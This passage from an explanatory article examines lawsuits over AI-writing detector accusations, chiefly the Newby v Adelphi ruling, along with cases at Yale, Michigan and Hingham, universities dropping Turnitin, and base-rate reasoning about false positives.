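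The next day Oelze wrote to Newby that he had expected Lacombe's office to make up its own mind, but that the system seemed to treat students as responsible by default. He suggested that Newby reply that he disagreed and that the essay "was not written with AI". Oelze may have been stating his own view or only suggesting what Newby could say. On 5 December Newby asked for an appeal, complaining that he had been given no fair hearing and no adviser. Lacombe refused two days later, saying that a group of faculty had reviewed the report and found the evidence good enough.

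Newby sued in July 2025 in the New York Supreme Court for Nassau County, which is a state trial court despite its name. In a case like this, the court reviews whether the university acted arbitrarily or substantially departed from its own rules, and does not decide for itself whether the student cheated.

### What the judge decided

On 28 January 2026, in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026), the judge annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record because both the evidence and the procedure were inadequate.

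Justice Randy Sue Marber held that Oelze's email "at a minimum, undermines both the strength and substance" of his own accusation. Because the university's finding rested on that accusation, the judge called the finding "without valid basis and devoid of reason". That conclusion depended on unusual evidence, since most students who contest a detector's score will not have an email from their professor that seems to support them.

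Marber found three procedural faults. Adelphi had not let Newby consult an adviser of his choice, although its code of conduct gave him that right. Lacombe had not considered the two detector results in Newby's favour. The same person had made the decision and ruled on the appeal, which made the right to appeal meaningless. Adelphi argued that a separate academic integrity code governed the case, but Marber found nothing in the conduct code that exempted accusations of this kind.

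In the ruling, the judge did not say that Turnitin's score was wrong or that detectors are unreliable, and did not decide who wrote the essay. CBS News reported that the court had found Newby did not use AI, which goes further than the ruling. LCW (2026), a law firm that advises schools, describes the ruling as a decision about fair process, which is more accurate but omits the judge's view that the accusation no longer had a basis.

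Adelphi should have considered the two 0% results, but they were not strong evidence. Suppose a detector clears 99% of honest essays and half of AI-written ones. A clean result then only cuts the odds of guilt by about half, and two independent ones cut them to about a quarter. A family can also try several detectors and submit only the favorable results. Still, the disagreement shows that one product's score of 100% was not a result every competent test would confirm.

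Newby's autism might have affected the score, but there is little research on this. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* cites anecdotes of people and detectors mistaking autistic people's writing for AI text, but says nobody has shown that their writing has the low perplexity researchers found in second-language essays. The tutor's help is another possible explanation, since Park and colleagues found that editing could change some detectors' results considerably.

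Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit* (2026) notes that American courts have usually been reluctant to overturn universities' decisions on academic integrity. It attributes Newby's success partly to the fact that the dispute was about what had happened rather than what counts as a violation. A trial court's ruling doesn't bind other courts, but this one shows universities clearly which mistakes to avoid. An institution that allowed the student an adviser, read the student's evidence and appointed a different person to hear the appeal would be much harder to beat in court, even if its detector was just as likely to be wrong.

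### Yale, Michigan and a case a student lost

In February 2025 a student in Yale's executive MBA programme sued the university in federal court over a final exam. According to his complaint, a teaching assistant found his answers suspiciously long and polished, and GPTZero then flagged some of them. He is a native French speaker and argues that detectors are biased against non-native English speakers. Yale suspended him for a year. He also alleges that administrators pressed him to confess falsely and suggested he could lose his immigration status.

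A court would have to decide whether the conversations happened as he alleges. If they did, a confession would have been very weak evidence. In the experiment by Edkins and Dervan, more than half of the innocent students admitted cheating to avoid a much milder penalty than losing the right to stay in the country.

A student suing the University of Michigan says an instructor took her formal, carefully structured style as a sign of AI, when it reflected her anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder. If she is right, the instructor misjudged her style, and banning detection software would not have prevented the mistake. As a public university, Michigan must meet constitutional standards of due process as well as follow its own rules.

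Students can lose in court when the school has evidence beyond a detector score. A high school in Hingham, Massachusetts, punished a student for using AI in a history project, and his parents sued. In November 2024 a federal judge refused to order the school to change his grade while the case continued. After Turnitin flagged the work, the teacher checked the document's revision history and found that the student had spent about 52 minutes on it, compared with seven to nine hours for his classmates. The project also cited books that don't exist. The judge thought the school had reasonably concluded that he had used AI without permission. The teacher might never have checked the history without the detector, but the school's case would have been nearly as strong without the Turnitin score.

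### Universities that have dropped detectors

Australian Catholic University stopped using Turnitin's AI detector in March 2025 after finding it ineffective. According to Australia's public broadcaster, the ABC, the university had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university called the figures substantially overstated but confirmed that it had dismissed about a quarter of referrals after investigating them. Some students waited months for a decision, with their results withheld.

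A quarter of the cases were dismissed, which means that hundreds of people, and perhaps more than a thousand, were investigated without a finding against them. The dismissal rate is not a false positive rate for detectors, because some students who were cleared may have cheated, some who were punished may have been innocent, and not every referral came from a detector.

Luckhurst (2026) reports in *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts as Concerns Mount* that Newcastle and Westminster have joined Southampton in deciding not to renew their Turnitin contracts, and that Newcastle will stop using the service after the 2026–27 academic year. These decisions cover the plagiarism checker as well as the AI detector, so they are not a judgment on AI detection alone.

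### Detectors as a reason to ask

Turnitin makes fairly modest claims for its detector. Its vice-president of AI, Josh Johnston, says in Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* that a score should be a "kick-off to a conversation". The company does not report scores below 20%, and it accepts missing some AI writing to avoid unfounded accusations. Responding to a study that found the scores inconsistent, Johnston pointed out that papers containing more AI text did get higher scores.

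Suppose that a tenth of 75,000 essays are AI-written, and that a good detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag 7,125 AI-written essays and 675 honest ones. About 91% of the flagged essays will be AI-written, so a teacher will have good reason to ask a flagged student about their essay, but a university that punishes every flagged student will punish 675 innocent people.

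Teachers will still suspect students if they give up detectors, and their unaided judgement may be worse than a detector's. People who judged chess games for signs of cheating did little better than chance, and the error rate of an instructor who distrusts a polished style is unmeasured.

Schnell suggests questions a teacher could ask, such as why the student chose a particular example or how the argument would change under a new assumption. The answers are new evidence, and the teacher can follow up on anything surprising. A version history can also help, if the student kept one. Some students who wrote every word will still answer badly because of nerves, a disability or limited spoken English, so a poor performance can't establish whether a student cheated either.

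The teacher also has to know which kinds of help the rules allow. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) warns that legitimate AI-assisted editing can raise a detector's score. A detector may therefore correctly flag a student's text as AI-assisted when the student only used a permitted grammar tool.

A teacher who uses a detector's score to start a conversation has to wait until after that conversation to impose a penalty. Newby received a zero three days before he met his professor.

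Universities could also test a detector before using it. Garland recommends running it on essays known to be written by humans, separately for each type of assignment and for groups such as second-language writers. Many universities have thousands of suitable essays from before ChatGPT. Such a test would reveal, for example, if a detector flags 1% of essays overall but 10% of those by international students.
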